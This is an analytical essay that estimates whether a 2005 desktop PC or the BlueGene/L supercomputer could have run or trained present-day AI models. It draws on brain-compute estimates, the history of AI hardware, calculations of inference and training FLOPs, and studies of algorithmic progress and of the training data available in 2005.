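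Byrnes started from Carlsmith's method and settled on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals at synapses per second, with one FLOP for each. He was willing to divide this by about 100, to 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s, because a program could carry out the brain's learning methods directly instead of imitating its cells. To be safe, he used 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as an upper limit. He estimated that one PC with a high-end gaming card would probably be enough, based on the RTX 4090, which can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. His estimate is for an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, three years after it becomes widely known how to build one. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a test that Byrnes considers easier to require much more computation, with a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

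Byrnes admitted that he had no justification for the factor of 100. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 video game console that generally ran at about 3 million cycles per second. In the 1990s, PCs running at 25 million cycles per second could imitate it well enough to play its games, but an almost perfect imitation needed 3 billion, 120 times as many. This example makes the factor of 100 more believable. But the programmers understood what the console's parts did and could check whether a shortcut worked by playing the game, while neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a neuron a program could leave out.

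Byrnes first guessed that an adult stores at most about 10 GB of information. He reasoned that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits, and that the rest of the cortex holds information at the same density. In June 2024 he raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thought the text alone might take 3 GB.

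He also conceded that he had been careless about the difference between how much information a brain uses and how much it can hold. Spare capacity may help a brain learn by letting it keep track of a huge number of unlikely ideas in case evidence builds up for one of them. He left his headline probabilities unchanged, even though a mind at the top of his new range would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 GB of memory.

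Jacob Cannell, who has made his own estimates of the computation AI needs, objected to the comparison with a graphics card, which reaches full speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so most of the numbers in its table would be zeros, and Cannell thought the card would have to perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to match the brain's 10¹⁴. He also expected memory bandwidth to be a bottleneck. He estimated that a mind with 10¹⁴ synapses needs 10¹⁴ bytes per second and the card supplies 10¹², so one mind would take about 100 cards.

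Byrnes replied that a program could store knowledge more compactly than the brain does. To show that this wouldn't require much more computation, he compared the language model GPT-3 with the brain. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. By his upper estimate, a tenth of the cortex does ten times that much in 0.3 seconds, the time he allowed for a thought. The comparison works only if one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as one human thought, which is hard to establish. Cannell's point about bandwidth also applies to the reference PC, which can move only 6 GB/s.

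Even if Byrnes is right, a 2005 PC was probably too slow. The lowest estimate his reasoning allows, 10¹¹ FLOP/s, is 20 times what the reference PC could sustain. A good graphics card of the period could reach that speed at its peak, but the PC had only 1 GB of working memory, a tenth of what he originally estimated a mind needs.

### A home computer from 1995

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that much older machines might be enough, in a written conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in March 2022 and Byrnes quotes. Ngo asked how far better algorithms alone could improve AI on existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if the best that humans could eventually achieve was "AGI on a home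 computer from 1995". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI with human-level abilities.) But he didn't know whether getting fairly close to that limit would take a hundred years or a thousand.

A typical home computer of 1995 ran at up to about 100 MIPS and had 8 or 16 MB of memory. If Yudkowsky is right, the reference PC had far more than enough. But he was describing the best program that people might ever write, so his claim gives no reason to expect such a program in the 2000s. Byrnes knew of no written justification for the claim.

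Byrnes did object that handling live video on a 286 takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which already adds up to more operations per second than the chip has clock cycles. That is true for the $80 webcam, which produces 9.2 million pixels a second, but not for video of 160 by 120 pixels at ten frames per second, which produces only 192,000. The objection therefore depends on the resolution and frame rate the program needs. Memory is a more serious limit. The 286 could use at most 16 MB, which is too little for Landauer's 125 MB, and Byrnes suspected that human-level thinking requires more knowledge than 16 MB can hold.

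There is no accepted way to calculate the minimum computation that intelligence needs. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* proposes a formula that would determine from a computer's design, speed and memory whether it could run a dangerously capable AI, but does not supply one. The post gives only two near-certain cases: a single Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, could not run such an AI, and the ten fastest supercomputers could. The reference PC falls somewhere in between.

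### Ten bits per second

One possible argument for a very low requirement is that people's actions contain only about 10 bits of information per second, so a slow computer might be able to match them. Zheng and Meister estimated this rate in a 2025 paper. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates for tasks such as solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games.

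Chess shows why this doesn't follow. A player often has about 35 legal moves in the middle of a game, so naming one takes log₂ 35, or about 5 bits. A program that picks a move at random produces those 5 bits with almost no computation. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes. Moravec estimated that ordinary chess programs needed 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 6 × 10¹⁴ instructions to examine that many, or more than 100 trillion for each bit of the move. The reference PC would have taken 29 hours to run them.

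Pocket Fritz also produced 5 bits per move, but it searched only a ten-thousandth as much as Deep Blue. So the length of an answer doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the computation needed to find a good one.

A low rate of output may be slightly better evidence about memory. Byrnes points out that storing 100 bits per second for 25 years takes 10 GB, and he thought even that rate seemed too high. But Zheng and Meister measured what people do, and people may store things that never affect their behaviour in a test.

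### How much computation perception needs

Moravec wrote in *ripples and puddles* that it can seem plausible that existing hardware is enough for reasoning, but that this is "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears handle megabytes of raw data per second, which he thought would overwhelm any computer built by then.

The reference PC could easily move megabytes per second, so the difficulty is how much computation each pixel needs. At 5 billion FLOP/s, the PC could perform about 540 operations on each pixel from the $80 webcam. Based on thirty years of robot vision, Moravec said a program needed about 100 MIPS to follow a road, 1,000 MIPS for a rough three-dimensional sense of its surroundings, and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. By that scale, the reference PC, at about 5,600 MIPS, was fast enough to guide a robot around a building but had only about half the speed needed to pick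 a part out of a full bin.

Self-driving car engineers have arrived at much larger figures. The computer that Tesla began fitting to its cars in 2019 could perform 144 trillion operations per second, almost 30,000 times as many as the reference PC, though the operations were simpler and the figure is a peak speed. Tesla's cars still needed a driver's supervision. One reader of Byrnes's post multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates per second. He concluded that a brain needs 68 TB of memory and 17 of the best data-centre chips of the time, even if they run at peak speed. Nearly all the operations he counted are for idle synapses.

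A car company chooses a computer it can afford, with room for later software, so its choice doesn't show the minimum computing power needed for driving. In October 2005 Stanley, a robot car from Stanford University, drove 132 miles through the Nevada desert in under seven hours. It carried six Pentium M computers, each roughly comparable to the reference PC. Its laser scanners measured distances, the organisers supplied the route, and the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. Driving on city streets is far harder, and no one has shown how small a computer could do it.

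### AI's access to faster computers

Moravec's other argument came from the history of AI research. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but according to Moravec the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell and the number of research groups rose, so each group bought cheaper machines. In the 1960s a computer with a good fraction of 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars. The price of 1 MIPS fell to $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 by 1990. After that the researchers' computers got faster, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

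Progress in AI picked up at the same time. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at 100 MIPS. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognised several thousand spoken words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that added another 100 MIPS, and it had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. In 1996 the program EQP proved a mathematical conjecture that people had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS machine would have needed nearly five years.

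The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen his examples from chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to depend on computing speed. These researchers worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec's history provides little evidence about those problems. Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available.

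Moravec answered that AI groups could rarely afford supercomputers, and that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they didn't need them. Some groups did get specialised parallel machines, but when Moravec tried one, a 4,096-processor Connection Machine, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. On Hanson's main point, he replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second, but in saying so he assumed the conclusion he was defending.

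The timing supports the narrower conclusion that slow computers held back research in the fields Moravec listed. Minsky himself wrote that AI only really began to grow in the 1960s, with faster machines and larger memories. In his article for the Foresight Institute, Hall added that because computing power was scarce, researchers had turned to methods that ran quickly on their machines, and so spent their effort optimising programs that weren't yet intelligent. None of this shows that the finished programs needed more than a 2005 PC. Sphinx II, for example, used about a fiftieth of the reference PC's speed.

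In his 1976 essay, Moravec compared AI with flight. He wrote that with enough power even "a shingle will fly", and that engineers improve wings most effectively once they have aeroplanes to learn from. Human-powered flight was one of his examples of how hard it is to fly with too little power. The following year a cyclist flew the Gossamer Condor around a figure-of-eight course on about a third of a horsepower. The Wright brothers had needed a 12-horsepower engine in 1903, and the Condor's designer could draw on more than seventy years of experience with powered aircraft.

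## What present AI programs would have needed from mid-2000s hardware

AI programs now do many things that no program could do in 2005, such as holding a conversation or naming the objects in a photograph. One can therefore test the claim that only the software was missing by calculating how these programs would have run on the reference PC and on BlueGene/L. Training and inference need separate calculations. Training sets a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Inference uses those parameters to give an answer and takes far less computation.

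### What limits the speed of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 of them make about 750 words of English. For each token, the model multiplies every parameter it uses by a number that depends on the text so far, then adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter:

FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × parameters in use

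The computer also has to read those parameters from memory for every new token. It can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower process limits how fast it produces tokens.

On modern chips, reading memory usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic. Willison (2023) quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of the A100, a data-centre chip, with the M2 chip in a MacBook. The A100 does about 200 times as much arithmetic per second but reads memory only about 20 times as fast. It therefore runs a language model for a single user only about 20 times faster, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

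The reference PC, by contrast, would be limited by its arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth. Programmers often round each parameter to 4 bits, which saves space but makes the model slightly less accurate. A model with 1 billion parameters then takes up 0.5 GB and fits in the PC's 1 GB of memory. At 6 GB/s, the PC could read the whole model 12 times a second. But each token takes 2 billion FLOPs, so at 5 billion FLOP/s the PC could produce at most about 2.5 tokens a second, or roughly 110 words a minute, a little slower than people speak. Single-precision arithmetic might speed this up, though the PC would also spend time unpacking the 4-bit numbers.

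Long inputs are a bigger difficulty. The model has to process the whole prompt before it answers, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 2 trillion FLOPs, or 400 seconds on the reference PC. The program can apply each parameter to many tokens at once, so it spends less time reading parameters, but it still has to do the same amount of arithmetic. Someone who asked for a summary of a 750-word article would wait nearly seven minutes for the first word. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add over half an hour.

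### What a small model can do

Qwen3-0.6B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has about 600 million parameters. Its base version scores about 53% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced in 2020, scored 44%. The reference PC could have run Qwen3-0.6B at about four tokens a second, so reading a 100-token exam question would have taken about 25 seconds.

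In 2005, a program that could converse on almost any subject and outscore GPT-3 on an exam would have fitted in the memory of an $800 computer, but nobody had anything like it on a machine of any size. People were therefore far from making full use of their hardware. Models of this size still make many factual mistakes and lose track of complicated instructions, so they don't show that the PC was sufficient for human-level AI.

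### Language models on old Macs

Enthusiasts have run small language models on computers from the period. Bild describes in *The PowerPC Has Still Got It* how Andrew Rossignol ran one on a 2005 PowerBook G4, an Apple laptop with a 1.5 GHz processor and 1 GB of memory. The model had 110 million parameters and wrote simple children's stories. At first it produced 0.77 tokens per second and took four minutes to write a short paragraph. Rossignol then rewrote the main calculation so that the processor worked on several numbers at once, which raised the speed to 0.88 tokens per second.

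Rossignol adapted llama2.c, a program that runs models of the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and used it to run the story-writing model on the PowerBook G4. MacRumors' *Software Engineer Runs Generative AI on 20-Year-Old PowerBook G4* (2025) incorrectly reported that the laptop ran Llama 2 itself. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, about 64 times as many as the story-writing model.

At 0.88 tokens per second, the laptop did about 190 million useful FLOPs per second (0.88 × 2 × 110 million parameters), a small fraction of what its processor could do. At four bytes per parameter, the model takes 440 MB, so the laptop read about 390 MB of parameters per second. Faster arithmetic barely helped, which suggests that memory limited its speed. With 6 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the reference PC might have reached 14 tokens per second.

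Rossignol's test also included a modern Intel server processor, which ran the model at 6.91 tokens per second. That is only about 1.5 billion FLOP/s, less than the reference PC could sustain, so the program was evidently using very little of the newer chip. The eightfold speedup in this test therefore understates twenty years of hardware progress.

Another hobbyist's announcement, *I built a local AI assistant that runs natively on Mac OS*, describes a program that reached 2.66 tokens per second on an older PowerBook G4. It can run several models, including one with a billion parameters, which it reads from disk in parts because the model doesn't fit in memory. The assistant can open applications and move files by writing short scripts, which it runs only after the user confirms. *TinyStories 260K for a 1998 iMac G3* provides code to run a much smaller model, with 260,000 parameters, on a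 home computer with 32 MB of memory.

The story-writing models ran on the PowerBook and the iMac, but they were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that Microsoft researchers generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No computer of 2005 could have trained those two larger models.

### Running large models from disk

Larger models would not have fitted in the PC's memory, but many would have fitted on its disk. The disk read only 60 MB/s, a hundredth of the speed of memory, so it would have limited how fast these models ran.

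The effect depends on how many of its parameters a model uses for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model has many separate blocks, called experts, and a small part of the network selects a few of them for each token. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a dense model with 70 billion parameters reads about 40 GB per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model released in 2025, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token.

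Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in November 2026 and describes it as state-of-the-art (Mistral, 2026). The model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up 525 GB, so the PC would have needed three disks to store it. The parameters used for one token take up 26 GB, which a disk would have taken about seven minutes to read.

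| Model at 4 bits per parameter | Size | Time per token on the reference PC | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story-writing model, 110 million parameters | 55 MB | 0.04 seconds | arithmetic |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.5 GB | 0.4 seconds | arithmetic |
| gpt-oss-120B | 59 GB | 43 seconds | disk |
| Mistral Large 4 | 525 GB | 7 minutes | disk |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 40 GB | 11 minutes | disk |

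At 43 seconds per token, gpt-oss-120B would take about a day to write 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning. Llama 3, from 2024, would take more than two weeks. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports scores of 33 for gpt-oss-120B and 10 for Llama 3 on a widely used index of AI ability. In about a year, better design had produced a more capable model that would run 15 times faster on the same mid-2000s hardware.

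People still run large models from disk, though with much faster disks. Willison (2026) reports a 209 GB version of Qwen 3.5 that produces 4.36 tokens per second. It would have fitted on the reference PC's disk. But the program keeps 5.5 GB of the model permanently in memory. The reference PC would have had to read that part from disk too, which would have taken about a minute and a half per token.

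Mistral Large 4 would have fit in two of BlueGene/L's 64 racks, each of which had 0.5 TB of memory. Each token takes 104 billion FLOPs, and two racks could do almost 9 trillion per second on LINPACK, so the arithmetic would have taken about 12 milliseconds. The processors would also have had to exchange results many times for each token. Even if that had taken ten times as long as the arithmetic, the two racks would have produced about eight tokens a second, faster than most people read.

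Two of the machine's 64 racks cost roughly $3 million as a proportional share of its total price. A large laboratory could therefore have afforded the hardware in 2005 if it had somehow received the model's parameters and the program to run them. But producing the parameters takes an enormous amount of computation, so it is misleading to say that "only the software was missing" if the software includes them.

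### Training AlexNet

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012, persuaded many researchers that neural networks were the best way to recognise images. It sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

Processing one picture takes AlexNet about 1.4 billion FLOPs. During training, the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which roughly triples the work. Training used 1.2 million pictures about 90 times each:

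3 × 1.4 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

Training AlexNet would have taken the reference PC about three years and BlueGene/L about half an hour. The researchers trained it in five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, which ran at about a third of their peak speed. A good graphics card of 2005, also running at a third of its peak, would have taken about six months. AlexNet's parameters alone would have filled 240 MB of the card's 256 MB of memory, so the programmer would have had to keep moving data in and out.

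Newer methods need much less computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training FLOPs. The reference PC could have done that much computation in under four weeks. The 1.2 million original images, which take up about 140 GB, would also have fitted on its disk.

Once trained, AlexNet could have recognised about three pictures a second on the PC. This supports Curtis's argument that vision software was missing "at any speed". Mid-2000s hardware was good enough to train and run AlexNet, and Yann LeCun and others had been training networks of the same general kind since the late 1980s. But AlexNet only labels pictures, which is a small part of what people do when they see.

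Finding a design that worked would have taken many trials, as with Moravec's vision programs, and the PC could have finished only one every three years. At four weeks per run, it could have tested about a dozen designs a year, but only by using methods that other people found on faster machines.

### Training language models

For a language model, a similar rule gives the work of training:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

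Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each token. Two are used to produce a prediction, as in inference, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, which followed in 2023, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

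The entry in the table below that needed the least computation is a new model about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but often wandered off the subject. Karpathy estimated that training it originally cost about $43,000. In early 2026 he reported that he could reach the same level for about $73 by renting eight H100 chips for three hours. Together those chips can do at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the usual number format. If they ran at half that speed, the training took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

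| Training | FLOPs | Reference PC | BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 3 years | 30 minutes |
| GPT-2 level, with the methods of 2026 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 250 years | 40 hours |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 800,000 years | 15 years |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 2 million years | 36 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 130 million years | 2,300 years |

These times generously assume that BlueGene/L sustains its LINPACK speed throughout. Even so, training GPT-4 in one year would have required about 2,300 such machines, costing about $230 billion.

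Qwen3-0.6B may be the most surprising entry, because the PC could run it so easily. Alibaba reports training it on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as were used for GPT-3. A company that expects millions of people to use a model has a good reason to do this, because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run than a larger one with less. The modest computation needed to run a small model is therefore a poor guide to how much was needed to produce it.

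Training also takes more memory. For each parameter, the computer usually stores its value, the latest adjustment and two running averages of earlier adjustments. These four numbers take four bytes each, or 16 bytes per parameter, which is 32 times as much as a 4-bit model needs for inference. With 1 GB of memory, the PC could train a model with at most about 60 million parameters without constantly using the disk.

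### How fast algorithms improve

The minimum computation needed for training could be much lower than these figures, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. They disagree widely about how fast this happens.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from the test results of 179 models. Hardly any test is useful for long, since it is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones. The researchers therefore combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability, using the models that had taken several tests to link them. They then assumed that

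capability = *k* × log(training FLOPs) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit from more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

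The weak point is *k*, which could be measured in only three families of Meta's Llama models. Using the value of *k* from the third family, the annual improvement is about 20-fold instead of four- or fivefold. The full range of estimates runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method. For each of several levels of ability, it identified the models that had reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the computation needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. The paper's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

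If GPT-4's level of ability became cheaper at these rates for three years, the effect would be very large:

| Reduction per year | Training FLOPs after three years | Reference PC | BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁵ | 130 million years | 2,300 years |
| 6 times | 9 × 10²² | 600,000 years | 10 years |
| 16 times | 5 × 10²¹ | 31,000 years | 7 months |
| 60 times | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 600 years | 4 days |

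The PC would not come close to GPT-4's level at any of these rates, but the best supercomputer of 2005 could reach it at the two higher ones.

There are good reasons to doubt the highest figures. The rates for individual ability levels in MIRI's data ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year, and a reader of the full version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The reader also suspected that a few inefficient models, trained with huge amounts of computation, had made later models look better. The author reran the analysis without two of these models, and the average fell from about 60 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. This addressed the concern about inefficient models but did not explain the wide spread in rates.

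A more basic problem is that "catch-up" progress includes help from models that already exist. A laboratory can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, or train it on text the larger one has written. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier model, BERT, with only 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation needed to train BERT first. In 2005 there was no such larger model, so a laboratory would have had to train one too.

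Epoch AI's author guesses that overall efficiency improves by about a factor of 10 a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50, but finds the implications hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, but the two don't look different enough for that. He thinks much of the improvement came from better training data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help more as models get bigger.

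### Why a small computer gains less

Gundlach and colleagues tested that second explanation. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much more training it needed. Together, the improvements they tested, including the change from an older design called the LSTM, made training less than 10 times more efficient at this size. When they added estimates from other work for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

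They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8 times at a low standard of performance to 29 times at a higher one. The researchers extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

- changing from LSTMs to early Transformers: 352 times
- a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of text: 3.7 times
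- everything else they included: 2.6 times

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. With only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, they think the total gain could be as little as 20.

A researcher in 2005 could have used the LSTM, which dates from 1997. In a year, the reference PC could do about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, close to the small end of the range, where later algorithms would have helped by a factor of tens. BlueGene/L could do 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, close to the large end, where the same algorithms would have helped by a factor of thousands. Better algorithms would therefore have helped the PC less than BlueGene/L, even though the PC needed them more.

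The large-scale figure is less certain than the small-scale one. The biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used under 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the researchers extrapolated their trend across about five orders of magnitude. They also warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments covered only training methods up to 2023 and did not test better data. Better data could help small models more than a new design does.

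### Whether researchers could have found the algorithms in 2005

Someone who believes that only software was missing could say that researchers should have invented the Transformer twelve years earlier. Mid-2000s hardware could have run at least a small test. Epoch AI reports that in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs. The reference PC could have done that much computation in just over two days. Training an LSTM to the same standard would have taken the PC about two weeks.

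So a researcher with one desktop and the right idea could have seen that the Transformer was better, but its importance would have been much harder to see, because most of its advantage appears only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues add that the field took years to find the best way to scale Transformers up. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the design in 2017, estimates that training the smaller of its two main models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The reference PC would have needed 21 years to do that much computation, and BlueGene/L about three hours.

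A University of Chicago team reviewed the history of algorithmic discoveries and ran a few small tests of its own. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the team's finding that the most important advances needed large amounts of computation to develop and test. A researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5 has likewise described many ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones. Ideas can also look useless in weak models and succeed in stronger ones. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or rewarding it for reasoning its way to a correct solution, might have seemed a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2, although both became very important later.

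Large experiments may not have been necessary to discover these methods. Researchers with plenty of computing power have little reason to look for ways to manage without it, and nobody has tried to rediscover the methods on old machines. Still, the most likely place to discover them in 2005 would have been a laboratory with a large share of a supercomputer, and BlueGene/L's owners had built it to simulate nuclear weapons.

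### The training data available in 2005

A common rule for dividing computation between a model's size and its training text is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, the reference PC could train a model of about 36 million parameters in a year, on 730 million tokens, or some 3 GB of text. BlueGene/L could train one of about 9 billion parameters on 170 billion tokens in the same time.

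Enough text existed to train a model on either the PC or BlueGene/L. In late 2005, the English Wikipedia contained several hundred million words, most of what the PC would have needed. In 2006, Google published counts of short word sequences from about a trillion words of public web pages. A trillion words is several times more than BlueGene/L could have used in a year, and more than GPT-3 was trained on. But Google released only the counts, so a university would have had to collect the pages itself. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages on which many later models were trained, didn't start until 2007.

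The quality of the available text would have been a bigger problem than its quantity. Raw web text contains a lot of advertising, repeated menus and nonsense, so developers now filter it heavily. For his cheap GPT-2-level model, Karpathy used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that researchers had selected with the help of a much larger language model. People in 2005 had no such model and would have had to write filtering rules or judge samples by hand. A team using the data of the time would therefore have needed more than the estimated 40 hours on BlueGene/L to reach GPT-2's level. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web collections differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, while one newer, carefully filtered collection reportedly gave a tenfold gain.

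Image-recognition programs would have lacked enough labeled pictures to learn from. Yahoo claimed in August 2005 that its search engine covered 1.6 billion pictures, over a thousand times as many as AlexNet needed. But Caltech 101, one of the main collections for testing recognition programs, had only about 9,000 labeled pictures in 101 categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building ImageNet in 2007. They found candidate pictures with search engines and paid tens of thousands of people to check them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks that had opened in November 2005.
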